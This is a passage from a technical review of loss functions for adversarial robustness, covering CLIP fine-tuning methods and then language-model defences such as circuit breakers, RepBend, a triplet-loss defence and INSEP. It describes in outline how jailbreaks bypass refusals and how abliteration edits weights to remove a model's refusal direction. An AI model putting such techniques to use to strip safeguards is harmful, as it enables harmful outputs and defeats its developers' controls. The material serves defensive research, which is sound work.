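The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, so gradient descent moves the anchor in the direction from a weighted average of the negatives to the positive. The triplet loss on squared distances gave the same direction, with a single negative in place of the average. The factor $1-P_p$ gradually shrinks the movement as the positive becomes more similar to the anchor than the negatives are, whereas a hinge would stop it abruptly.

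A low InfoNCE loss also guarantees a lead. If the loss is ℓ, none of the exponentials in the sum can exceed $e^\ell - 1$, and so

$$s_p - s_k \ge -\tau \ln(e^\ell - 1)$$

for every negative. At τ = 0.1, a loss of 0.1 means that the positive leads every negative by at least 0.22. If the trainer computes the loss on an attacked image, any value below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the positive is still the closest example. The guarantee covers the whole perturbation budget only if the attack found the worst perturbation, which is the usual weak point of adversarial training.

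### What the temperature does

Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.6 with the positive, 0.5 with a near negative and 0.1 with a far one. The table gives the softmax probabilities at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Positive | Near negative | Far negative | Near negative's share of the push | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.242 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 98% | 2.7 |
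| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0 | 100% | 0.005 |

At a temperature of 1, the far negative still gets 40% of the push, although it is too far away to change the decision. At 0.1, nearly all of the push goes to the near negative. At 0.01, the total push is close to zero, because the positive's lead of 0.1 over the near negative is ten times the temperature. If an attack swapped the top two similarities, giving the near negative 0.6 and the positive 0.5, the loss at 0.01 would jump to about 10 and the total push to about 100.

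InfoNCE at a very low temperature τ is close to a triplet loss with the hardest negative and a margin of zero, since its value multiplied by τ approaches $\max(0, \max_k s_k - s_p)$. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) applies this by using a low temperature to separate fine subclasses and a higher one for broad classes.

At the other extreme, as τ grows, the loss stops being relative. Every probability approaches 1/(K+1) whatever the similarities are, so the pull and each push have a fixed size, and the loss becomes a sum of absolute terms. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) reports that a simple loss of this kind performed much worse than the softmax version. This is fairly clear evidence for relative weighting, but it comes from learning representations without labels and without attacks, so it doesn't show that the weighting also makes a network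 more robust.

### Contrastive pretraining with attacked images

SimCLR, a widely used method of self-supervised learning, applies InfoNCE to unlabelled photographs. Two random crops or recolourings of a photograph form the anchor and the positive, and the other photographs in the batch supply the negatives. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), Jiang and colleagues (2020) and Fan and colleagues (2021) developed adversarial versions of this approach, which also need no human labels. They generally add attacked images to the comparison, so that an attacked image must match its own source better than other photographs.

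*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) splits the job in two. Its method, DeACL, first trains an encoder contrastively on clean images and then makes it robust in a separate stage that has no negatives. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) gives the objective for that stage, with f for the pretrained encoder and $f_R$ for the robust copy:

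$$L = d\big(f_R(x), f(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(f_R(x_{adv}), f_R(x)\big), \qquad \gamma = 2$$

The benchmark defines d as cosine similarity, but d must be a cosine distance, since training minimises L. Both terms are absolute. The first keeps the clean embedding where the original encoder put it, and the second pulls the attacked embedding towards the clean one. Sim-CLIP's loss resembles the second term and has no equivalent of the first.

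The DeACL paper reports state-of-the-art robustness with much less training, and DeACL was still chosen for the benchmark two years later because it was robust and efficient. Dropping the negatives from the adversarial stage therefore did not make it less robust than its contrastive predecessors. But the clean stage had already used a relative loss to separate the representations of different images, and DeACL changed the training schedule as well as the loss. The results support only the narrower conclusion that a good encoder can become robust without further contrast, which is also the premise of FARE.

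In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) went back to using contrast in the adversarial stage. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with InfoNCE, using images attacked with PGD and C&W as positives, then froze it and added a linear classifier. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was 68.67% under PGD but only 55.28% under the single-step attack at the same budget. These results are weak evidence for InfoNCE as a defence. An iterative attack should do more damage than a single-step one, so the higher accuracy under PGD is a warning sign of gradient masking or a badly tuned attack. They also did not run AutoAttack, and they compared their ResNet-50 with defences on several other architectures.

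### Class descriptions as negatives

Mao, Geng and others introduced TeCoA in 2023; three of them had also worked on triplet adversarial training. With φ for CLIP's image encoder, ψ for its frozen text encoder, $t_k$ for the description of class k and z for an attacked image of class y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))}}$$

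TeCoA's loss is InfoNCE with the attacked image as the anchor, the description of its class as the positive and the descriptions of the other 999 ImageNet classes as negatives. The loss is relative and scale-free. The negatives come from a fixed list, whereas SimCLR's change with every batch. Training requires a label for each image to identify the positive.

This version of the formula, from Schlarmann and colleagues, has no temperature. As written, it could never give the correct class a probability above 0.7%, even with a cosine of 1 for the correct description and −1 for all the others. The code presumably multiplies the cosines by a large constant, as CLIP does.

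Schlarmann and colleagues object that the loss depends only on the ImageNet descriptions. An embedding can move far relative to any other text without affecting the loss, as long as it stays closest to the right ImageNet class. ImageNet has few classes for cars, for instance, so TeCoA does little to preserve the difference between two similar car models.

### FARE and TeCoA under one recipe

To compare the two losses, Schlarmann's group trained both methods on ImageNet with the same encoder (CLIP's ViT-L/14), batch size, optimiser, and numbers of epochs and PGD steps. The table gives percentage accuracy under the first two attacks in AutoAttack, on ImageNet and averaged over 13 other datasets.

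| Encoder | Trained at | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
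| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA is far ahead on ImageNet, by 11 points when both models are trained and tested at 4/255. The version trained at 2/255 also beats the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images, which shows how much it learned from the labels.

On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on average. The gap is widest on car models and flowers. On the cars, accuracy fell from 77.9% with the original encoder to 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. TeCoA did better on satellite images, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 22.5% with TeCoA and 18.3% with FARE. The two methods are much closer in robust accuracy, and neither is consistently better.

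TeCoA is more robust than FARE to perturbations larger than those used in training. At 4/255, the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 leads its FARE counterpart by 6.5 points on the other datasets. With a smaller encoder trained at 1/255, the two methods are about equal at 1/255 (38.2% for TeCoA and 38.0% for FARE), but TeCoA leads by 26.6% to 20.1% at 2/255 and by 9.6% to 2.9% at 4/255. A softmax loss keeps increasing the correct class's margin after the decision is already right, which may help the encoder withstand larger perturbations. That would be an advantage of the relative loss, though TeCoA's use of labels could also explain the result.

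In LLaVA, FARE's advantage is mostly on clean images. For the encoders trained at 4/255, the average score on clean images across two captioning and two question-answering datasets was 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the average was 26.3 with FARE and 24.0 with TeCoA. LLaVA was also less likely to report objects that weren't in the picture when it used FARE. In the forced-caption and jailbreak tests, TeCoA did about as well as FARE.

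The same group measured how far each method moved the embeddings of 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean squared distance from the original encoder's clean embedding.

| Image | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 236.9 | 32.7 | 292.7 | 47.6 |
| Attacked at 4/255 | 903.8 | 301.9 | 103.9 | 335.0 | 81.9 |

The clean row fits TeCoA's lower clean accuracy on other tasks, since its loss doesn't mention the original embedding.

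The attacked row is more relevant to the choice between absolute and relative terms. TeCoA's attacked embeddings are four times as far from the original encoder's embeddings as FARE's are, yet TeCoA classifies more attacked ImageNet images correctly. So, as the case for relative losses assumes, a large displacement doesn't necessarily mean a wrong decision. The row doesn't show how far an attack moves TeCoA's embeddings from TeCoA's own clean ones, because every distance is measured from the original encoder's embeddings.

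The shared recipe is not neutral, because Schlarmann and colleagues tuned it with FARE's loss. They rejected a higher learning rate that improved robustness on ImageNet by about five points, because it lowered clean accuracy on other datasets. They also checked that the recipe suited TeCoA. On the smaller encoder, their version of TeCoA reached 70.3% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 54.6% for the version TeCoA's developers had released. The two had about the same average robustness on the other datasets.

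*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different shared recipe and got a very different result. It trained TeCoA and FARE at 1/255 on the smaller encoder, with only two PGD steps and a learning rate ten times as high. Over 14 datasets, TeCoA averaged 32.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, and FARE averaged 21.0%. FARE kept its advantage on clean images, with 59.5% against 51.4%.

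The short training attack may explain part of FARE's deficit. While the encoder still equals the original, the distance that FARE's attack maximizes has zero value and zero gradient at the clean image. An attack that starts there has no gradient to follow on its first step, and an attack that starts from random noise has only two steps to find a good direction. TeCoA's cross-entropy has a usable gradient from the beginning.

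Comparing TeCoA with FARE would not isolate the effect of the relative term, even with a neutral training recipe. TeCoA uses labels, text and cosines, whereas FARE uses none of these and compares each image with its own frozen target, which TeCoA does not have. The two methods also train on different attacks, because each generates its attacks by maximising its own loss.

### Three losses on one frozen encoder

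Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, ran what looks like the missing experiment. They started from UniBind, a model that maps images, video, audio and other data into one space, and left its encoders frozen. For each type of data they added a small network, or head, on top of the encoder. The head first learned to reproduce the clean embeddings and then trained on attacked examples with one of three losses:

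- L2, the squared distance between the head's output for the attacked example and the clean embedding.
- Cross-entropy over the cosines with fixed class centres, as in TeCoA.
- InfoNCE over a batch of clean and attacked examples, at a temperature of 0.07.

Only the L2 head was trained without labels. Liao and colleagues' InfoNCE loss requires labels because its formula counts all examples of the same class as positives, although they describe it as free of class-level supervision.

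They write that L2 performs worst and collapses quickly under attack, but their results contradict this for four of the eight datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy for three of them: thermal images (with or without a person), point clouds of 3D objects, and recordings of everyday sounds.

| Data | Loss | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | L2 | 63.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
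| Thermal | Cross-entropy | 74.5 | 93.0 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Thermal | InfoNCE | 83.5 | 42.3 | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| Point clouds | L2 | 47.8 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 48.7 |
| Point clouds | Cross-entropy | 31.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Point clouds | InfoNCE | 49.6 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| Audio | L2 | 19.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 30.9 |
| Audio | Cross-entropy | 40.1 | 35.4 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Audio | InfoNCE | 63.5 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 15.1 |

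At 8/255, L2 beats InfoNCE on all three, by 58 points on thermal images. It also leads on one of the two video datasets, by 34.6% to 30.2%. InfoNCE leads on the other video dataset, both sets of photographs and data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. For thermal images and audio, the group also tried smaller and larger heads, and L2 still beat InfoNCE at 8/255 with every head size.

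A more serious problem is that accuracy often rises with the perturbation budget. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy under the worst perturbation can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. It also can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. Yet in all six L2 and cross-entropy rows of the table, accuracy at 8/255 is higher than clean accuracy. AutoAttack can't produce this result when it attacks the complete model, because it counts any input the model already gets wrong as an error.

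The most likely explanation is that the test attacks never targeted the heads. Liao and colleagues generated the training attacks in advance, with one component of AutoAttack at 8/255. They describe the evaluation attack for a classifier made of the frozen encoder and the class centres, but don't say whether the gradients also passed through the trained head. If the gradients didn't, the test measures how well a head can undo an attack on a model without that head.

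That would also explain the 98.6%. An attack that raises the loss of the true label pushes images with a person in a different direction from images without one. A head trained on attacked images can learn to infer the class from that direction, and a bigger push makes this easier. An attacker who knew about the head could choose another direction.

So the experiment says little about which loss makes a model robust. It does show that InfoNCE can let embeddings drift away from the class centres. On clean audio, the average cosine between a recording and the centre of its class was 0.28 in the original model, 0.45 after training with cross-entropy and 0.16 after InfoNCE. Cross-entropy names the centres in its loss, whereas InfoNCE compares the examples only with one another and could rotate all of them together without any penalty. (Sim-CLIP has the same gap.)

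Liao's group also prove what they call a robustness bound for InfoNCE. It limits how much the loss can differ between two encoders whose embeddings of each image are close together. But the bound assumes this closeness, and training with InfoNCE does nothing to ensure it. A similar bound holds for any smooth loss on the same cosines. The InfoNCE bound also contains a factor of 2/τ, which is about 29 at the temperature they used.

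### Contrastive fine-tuning on web images

Xing and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training more closely. Their method, AdvFLYP, replaces ImageNet with a million images and their captions from the web. The model is trained to match each attacked image to its own caption over the 255 other captions in the batch, and each caption to its own image. The attack perturbs all the images in a batch jointly to raise this contrastive loss.

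AdvFLYP averaged 34.9% accuracy over 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 32.2% for TeCoA. On clean images it averaged 54.3%, compared with TeCoA's 51.4%. It also led at 2/255, with 19.0% to TeCoA's 16.6%. Testing with AutoAttack matters here because TGA-ZSR, a successor to TeCoA that adds a term on the model's attention, scored 37.9% under ten-step PGD, ahead of AdvFLYP's 36.0%, but 0.07% under AutoAttack.

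Xing's group also used the contrastive loss on ImageNet, with class names as captions, to test whether the gain came from the loss or the data. With the data held fixed, the gain disappeared. Robust accuracy was 31.2%, a point below TeCoA's, and clean accuracy was 51.7%, almost the same as TeCoA's.

This test puts the contrastive loss at a slight disadvantage. In a batch of 256 images from 1,000 classes, about one image in five shares its class with another. Images of the same class have identical captions, so the loss treats a correct caption as a negative. Both losses are relative, so the test compares sources of negatives and doesn't address whether to use negatives at all.

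Richer text made more difference. Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet image, and contrastive training on these descriptions with two extra regularisation terms reached 36.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same terms with web data gave 37.7%, while TeCoA with both terms reached only 33.9% on ImageNet with class names.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also focus on text in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. They attacked images from six animal classes to reduce their similarity to "A photo of a" plus the class name. The attack reduced this similarity for every image, but similarity to richer descriptions of the class fell for only 64.8% of the images, and for 28.6% when the measure also compared parts of the image separately. Some images matched the richer descriptions better than before the attack.

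SAFT, a method from Zhang and colleagues, has a language model write several descriptions of each class, filters out the irrelevant ones, and perturbs the image to lower its average similarity with the right class's remaining descriptions. They report that training on these attacks raises average robust accuracy on 15 zero-shot datasets by at least 3.85% over earlier methods. The attack objective is absolute because it includes only the similarity with the right class, not with the wrong ones. An image can lose similarity with every class and still get the right label, so better descriptions are a more plausible cause of the gain than a sharper comparison between classes.

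CLIP was originally trained with batches of around 32,000 pairs, which give each image many negatives. In AdvFLYP, batches smaller than 256 gave poor results, but increasing the size to 512 or 1,024 improved clean accuracy and reduced robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that a joint attack on more images is harder to optimise, so the model is trained on weaker adversarial examples.

AdvFLYP's regularisation terms are a more direct example of combining relative and absolute losses. One penalises the distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. It pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the new encoder's embedding of the clean image and towards the original encoder's embedding of the same attacked image. The latter is an odd target, since the attack may have corrupted it. The other term matches softmax probabilities over the captions in the batch instead of the embeddings.

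| Loss | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 34.9% | 54.3% |
| With the distance penalty | 35.0% | 57.5% |
| With probability matching | 37.4% | 53.9% |
| With both | 37.7% | 55.8% |

The absolute distance penalty added 3.2 points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Matching probabilities, which depend on the gaps between similarities, added 2.5 points of robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy. But when each was added to TeCoA, probability matching improved both measures more, adding 1.7 points of robustness and 2.9 of clean accuracy, compared with 0.8 and 1.0 for the distance penalty.

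## Language models: how the loss terms are built

A harmful request usually has no harmless version to serve as a target, so the main language-model defences keep the representations of benign text in place and move those of harmful text away from their original positions. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its refusals, may still make the defended model begin an answer, but the later layers no longer receive the representations they would have turned into a usable answer.

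*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* argues that the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that elicited it, so a defender who disrupts that representation shouldn't need to anticipate each attack. This assumes that every attack produces representations like those the training data produces.

Producing harmful representations takes some work, because a safety-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests and so never enters the state that the defender wants to disrupt. The circuit-breaker training set for Llama 3 therefore contains harmful answers without the requests. Simko and colleagues also insert a small attack module at a random layer and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. In the version of their defence that uses this module, 30% of the harmful representations come from it. They call these "hard negatives" because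 they resemble benign representations, although they are the anchors in the loss for harmful text.

In the formulas below, b is the original model's representation of a benign text, and b′ is the representation of the same text in the model being trained. The vectors u and u′ are the corresponding representations of a harmful text.

### Circuit breakers

The circuit-breaker loss has one term for each kind of text:

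$$L_{\text{CB}} = c_r\,\|b'-b\|_2 + c_s \max\big(0,\cos(u',u)\big)$$

The first term keeps the representations of benign text close to their original values. The original algorithm uses the plain Euclidean distance, whose gradient with respect to b′ has the same magnitude however far b′ has drifted. Simko and colleagues print the distance squared, which would make the gradient grow with the drift.

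The second term turns u′ away from u until they are at right angles. The cut-off at zero then switches the term off, so training doesn't go on to point u′ in the opposite direction. Both terms are absolute, but the first measures length and the second measures angle.

Over 150 training steps, the weight $c_s$ falls from α to α/2 while the weight $c_r$ rises from zero to α/2. α is 10 for Llama 3 8B and 5 for Mistral 7B. Training therefore starts by disrupting harmful text and gradually puts more weight on preserving benign text.

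An earlier method, RMU, pushed harmful representations towards a fixed random vector with a large length, which needed careful tuning. The cosine term needs no target length, but it also leaves the length of u′ free. The circuit-breaker developers observed that the lengths often increased dramatically on harmful text, although no term asked for it. There is a simple geometric reason why this could happen. Suppose the network adds to u a vector at right angles to it and ten times as long. The cosine between the sum and u is

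$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+10^2}} \approx 0.10$$

so the loss has fallen by 90% without the network removing any part of the old vector.

At the first step u′ equals u, so the gradient of the cosine term is zero, as it is for any parallel vectors. In exact arithmetic neither loss term would change the network's weights, so rounding errors presumably get training started.

### RepBend

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, took their idea from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour during use by adding the difference between two sets of activations. Their method, RepBend, builds such differences into a training loss:

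$$L_{\text{RB}} = \tfrac12\|b'-b\|_2 - \alpha\|u'-u\|_2 - \beta\,C + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first term again holds the representations of benign text in place, and the second pushes those of harmful text away by Euclidean distance. The third term draws the representations of harmful prompts towards a common direction, using C, the average cosine similarity between all pairs in a set of them. The last term is the KL divergence between the original and new models' output probabilities on benign text. The published settings are α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3.

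The set used for C includes harmful prompts followed by either refusals or harmful answers. The refusals also count as safe text in the first term, which keeps them near their old positions. The clustering term can therefore pull harmful answers towards the direction of existing refusals. Circuit breakers have no such target for harmful text.

The Euclidean push has no cut-off. Each further unit of distance lowers the loss by α, however far u′ has already moved, so the loss has no minimum. With α = 0.5, the first two terms have equal weight, so moving benign and harmful representations equally far would leave the sum of these terms unchanged. Only the clustering and KL terms would then affect the loss.

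Training has to stop before the push does too much damage. Yousefpour and colleagues tried 150, 300, 450 and 600 steps, and chose 300 for Mistral 7B and 450 for Llama 3 8B. They acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the weights of the loss terms.

### The triplet defence

Simko and colleagues replace the separate terms with two triplet losses. Let $\bar u'$ be the mean of the new harmful representations in a batch. The losses are

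$$L_{\text{benign}} = \max\big(0,\; d(b',b) - d(b',\bar u') + m_b\big)$$

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\; d(u',\bar u') - d(u',u) + m_h\big)$$

and the full loss is a weighted sum of the two with a KL term on benign outputs. The distance d adds Euclidean and cosine distance with equal weight. The margins are $m_b = 500$ and $m_h = 1500$.

In the loss for harmful text, the mean is the positive and the text's old representation, u, is the negative. If the new representation, u′, is 300 from the mean and 1,000 from u, then with a margin of 1,500 the loss is 300 − 1,000 + 1,500 = 800, so training continues to pull u′ towards the mean and push it away from u. If u′ is 200 from the mean and 1,800 from u, the same sum is −100, which is below zero, so the loss is zero.

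The loss for benign text uses the mean as the negative, so benign text must stay closer to its old position than to the harmful cluster. The other two methods have no term that directly separates benign from harmful text.

These two losses do not specify where the harmful cluster should go, and they allow all harmful texts to end up at the same point. Such a collapse would be a failure in an image encoder, but it is part of the aim here because Simko and colleagues want the model to give uniform replies, such as refusals or warnings, instead of detailed answers to each request.

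| Method | Holds benign text in place | Pushes harmful text away | Draws harmful texts together | When the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | No | At a right angle |
| RepBend | Euclidean distance and KL on outputs | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Never |
| Triplet defence | Mixed distance and KL on outputs | Mixed distance | Mixed distance to the batch mean | When the gap between two distances reaches 1,500 |

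### Are the first two methods special cases?

Simko and colleagues prove that circuit breakers and RepBend are special cases of their loss. The proof lets each of the four distances be a different function, including a "null distance" that is always zero.

For circuit breakers, set both distances to the mean to zero. In the benign loss, use squared Euclidean distance for what remains and a margin of zero. The hinge then has no effect, because a squared distance is never negative. In the harmful loss, use cosine distance and a margin of 1:

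$$\max\big(0,\; 0 - (1-\cos(u',u)) + 1\big) = \max\big(0,\cos(u',u)\big)$$

This is the circuit-breaker term, so the algebra is correct for the squared version of the retain term. But the null distance removes the comparison, leaving only a threshold on a single similarity. The same step would turn FARE's loss, or any other penalty on one distance, into a triplet loss.

Simko and colleagues also compare circuit breakers to DrLIM, a pairwise contrastive loss from 2006 of the same type as the one in the image-retrieval experiment. This comparison is more informative because it shows that the circuit-breaker loss is absolute and has a stopping point.

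RepBend takes two steps. The first is to rewrite its clustering term, which compares all pairs, as a distance to a mean. Scale the n vectors in the set to length 1 and let μ be their average. Then

$$C = \frac{n\|\mu\|_2^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

and the average cosine between the vectors and μ is exactly $\|\mu\|_2$. Both quantities rise as the vectors line up, so raising C is equivalent to shrinking the average cosine distance to the mean. The two have different gradients, however. Simko and colleagues' derivation skips over this by treating μ as if it also had length 1.

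The second step puts this pull and RepBend's Euclidean push inside one hinge, with a margin so large that the hinge is always active. The gradient of any such triplet loss is the sum of an absolute pull and an absolute push.

The derivation obtains the older methods by removing the relative part of the loss, using a null distance for one and an unlimited margin for the other. This shows that one formula can express all three methods, but not that the older ones already compared distances or that adding a comparison improves them. The derivation also treats RepBend's clustered set as if it contained only the kind of harmful representations that the push term acts on. But the set includes refusals, which give the cluster a target, and the triplet defence has no equivalent to them.

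### What the margin fixes

The margin in the triplet defence addresses a problem with RepBend, whose loss can fall without limit. All three terms of the triplet defence are at least zero, so its total loss has a lower bound. Once the gap between the two distances reaches the margin, widening it further no longer reduces the loss. Simko and colleagues say this lets them choose the number of training steps without worrying about divergence, and they train for 1,100 steps.

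A comparison of distances isn't necessary for this. Circuit breakers already stop at a right angle, and a Euclidean push could stop just as well at a fixed distance:

$$\max\big(0,\; m - \|u'-u\|_2\big)$$

This term is absolute, bounded and no harder to compute. The improvement in stability therefore supports using a cut-off in general, and only the joint cut-off is specific to the triplet loss.

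### Margins of 500 and 1,500

A margin has the same units as the distance it applies to. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so almost all of a gap of 1,500 has to come from the Euclidean part.

The gradients are just as unequal. The gradient of a Euclidean distance always has length 1, while that of a cosine distance has length at most one divided by the length of the vector, which is less than 0.016 for a vector of length 64. Simko and colleagues mix the two measures because cosine similarity captures meaning but ignores scale, yet with equal weights the mixture is nearly a pure Euclidean distance. The cosine part may still matter. RepBend's clustering term also has a small weight, and Yousefpour's group found that removing it made Llama 3 much less safe.

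The figure of 1,500 can be compared with the standard length of a language model's internal vectors. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which the defences act on. Before each sublayer processes this vector, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard length. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that this length is the square root of the number of dimensions, apart from a small learned adjustment. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which gives a length of 64.

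The length of a model's activation vectors varies before normalisation. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that it often grows by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers steered a Llama model by adding vectors of length 8 to 14 to its activations. If additions of that size can change what the model writes, the activation vectors are probably tens of units long, not thousands.

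Within a layer, most vectors have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found that in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the vector for a text's last token had a standard deviation of only about 2% to 8% of the mean. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that the first token is an exception in Llama and Qwen models.

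If the typical length is 64, two vectors of that length can be at most 128 apart, even when they point in opposite directions. Rotating a harmful representation alone therefore cannot satisfy a margin of 1,500. If the cosine part contributes 2, the network has to lengthen the representation to at least 1,434, more than 22 times its original length.

This calculation measures the distance for one token's vector at a time, as Simko and colleagues define it. If their code pools the distance over a whole text, the margin is less extreme. Over 500 tokens, an equal displacement of about 67 per token would give a pooled distance of 1,500, and turning each vector by roughly 63 degrees would be enough to produce it.

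Lengthening a vector can matter even though the next sublayer rescales its input, because the residual stream itself keeps its length and later layers can only add to it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that the longer this vector is, the harder it is for later layers to change its direction. If a later layer adds a vector of length 10, it can turn a residual vector of length 64 by up to 9 degrees, but one of length 1,500 by only 0.4 degrees. A very long harmful representation could therefore leave later layers with little influence on the result. This may be one way these defences produce incoherent text, and it would apply equally to circuit breakers, whose harmful representations also grow.

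The large margin also affects benign text. By the triangle inequality, when the harmful loss is zero, the mean $\bar u'$ is about 1,500 or more from every old harmful representation. If all the original vectors have length 64, the mean is then at least 1,372 from every old benign representation. Suppose training moves a benign representation by δ. Its distance from the mean is still at least 1,372 − δ, so

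$$L_{\text{benign}} \le \max\big(0,\; \delta - (1372-\delta) + 500\big) = \max(0,\; 2\delta - 872)$$

which is zero for any δ up to 436. A benign representation could move by almost seven times its own length without any penalty from the triplet losses. An absolute retain term would pull it back from the first unit.

The KL term, which is absolute and acts on the outputs, would then have to preserve the model's normal behaviour by itself. It has the largest weight of the three terms, 0.9. This fits the stated aim of Simko and colleagues, who don't require benign representations to match exactly as long as the most likely outputs do.

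The same margin is also a different fraction of the vector's length in different models and layers. Simko and colleagues apply one pair of margins to layers 20 to 31, although vectors lengthen with depth, and they reuse the pair for Mistral 7B. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in steering, where researchers usually report strengths in raw units. It sets the strength to a fraction of the residual vector's length, because that length grows with model size. A margin defined as a fraction of the original vector's length would likewise be comparable across layers and models, but a network could still satisfy it by stretching the new vector.

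### Are relative distances more meaningful?

Simko and colleagues justify comparing distances by saying that relative distances "are more meaningful in embedding spaces", but they report no experiment that tests this claim separately.

The claim is reasonable for a search engine or an image classifier, where the result depends on which example or class is nearest.

After a middle layer of a language model produces u′, the next layer applies fixed or lightly modified weights to it. No later component compares the distance from u′ to the harmful mean with the distance from u′ to its old position, and there is no decision boundary halfway between those two points. For benign text, how much the vector has changed seems more relevant than how that change compares with the distance to a harmful cluster.

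The comparison between benign and harmful text is easier to defend, because a model that should answer one and break down on the other has to distinguish them somewhere. But an absolute term could also require a minimum distance between the two, so the need for separation doesn't determine whether the term should be relative or absolute.

The premise also conflicts with the fixed margin. If distances are meaningful only relative to each other because the scale of the space is arbitrary, then a margin of 1,500 is arbitrary too.

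A fair test would keep the same distances, data, weights and number of steps, and give each distance its own threshold. For harmful text, the loss would become

$$\max\big(0,\; d(u',\bar u') - m_1\big) + \max\big(0,\; m_2 - d(u',u)\big)$$

which pulls and pushes towards the same kind of arrangement without comparing the two distances. Simko and colleagues' ablations instead remove whole distances. Their comparison with the published RepBend model changes the distance measure and the length of training along with the margin.

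The harmful loss may also have stayed above zero for most of training, so that the hinge had no effect. If u′ rarely moved far enough to reach the margin, the loss behaved like two absolute terms, as it would with an unlimited margin. The share of triplets with zero loss at each stage of training would show how much the comparison affected training.

### INSEP's scale-free ratio

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative loss term whose value doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. It defends against a different attack, abliteration, in which someone with the model's weights edits them to remove its refusals. The attacker averages the activations for harmful prompts and for benign prompts, takes the difference between the two averages as the "refusal direction", and changes the weights so that the model can no longer add anything to its activations in that direction.

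INSEP tries to make that direction uninformative. Let p be the projection of an activation onto the direction, and let U and S be batches of harmful and benign prompts. At each layer the loss measures

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p]-\mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_U[p]+\mathrm{Var}_S[p]}$$

which is the squared gap between the two averages divided by the spread within the two groups.

Suppose the harmful projections average 6 and the benign ones 2, each with a variance of 1. The ratio of the squared gap between the averages to the sum of the variances is 16/2 = 8. If the network halves all its activations, the averages become 3 and 1 and the variances 0.25, so the ratio is 4/0.5, which is still 8. A loss on the gap alone would have dropped from 4 to 2. The network can lower the ratio only by making the gap smaller relative to the spread, either by bringing the averages closer together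 or by widening the spread.

At each step, INSEP re-estimates the direction and trains on the harmful and benign prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart. This is similar to choosing hard negatives, except that the hard cases are the well-separated ones. The loss averages the ratio over the layers where it is highest (or over all layers, depending on a setting) and divides the result by its value before training. This puts the loss on a scale comparable to the other terms, so it doesn't need a margin in the hundreds.

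The other loss terms act on the model's outputs. They train it to keep its existing refusals and normal answers, and to refuse even when an attacker has supplied a compliant opening. Without them, the model could make harmful and benign prompts indistinguishable by losing the ability to recognise harm, and it would then stop refusing.

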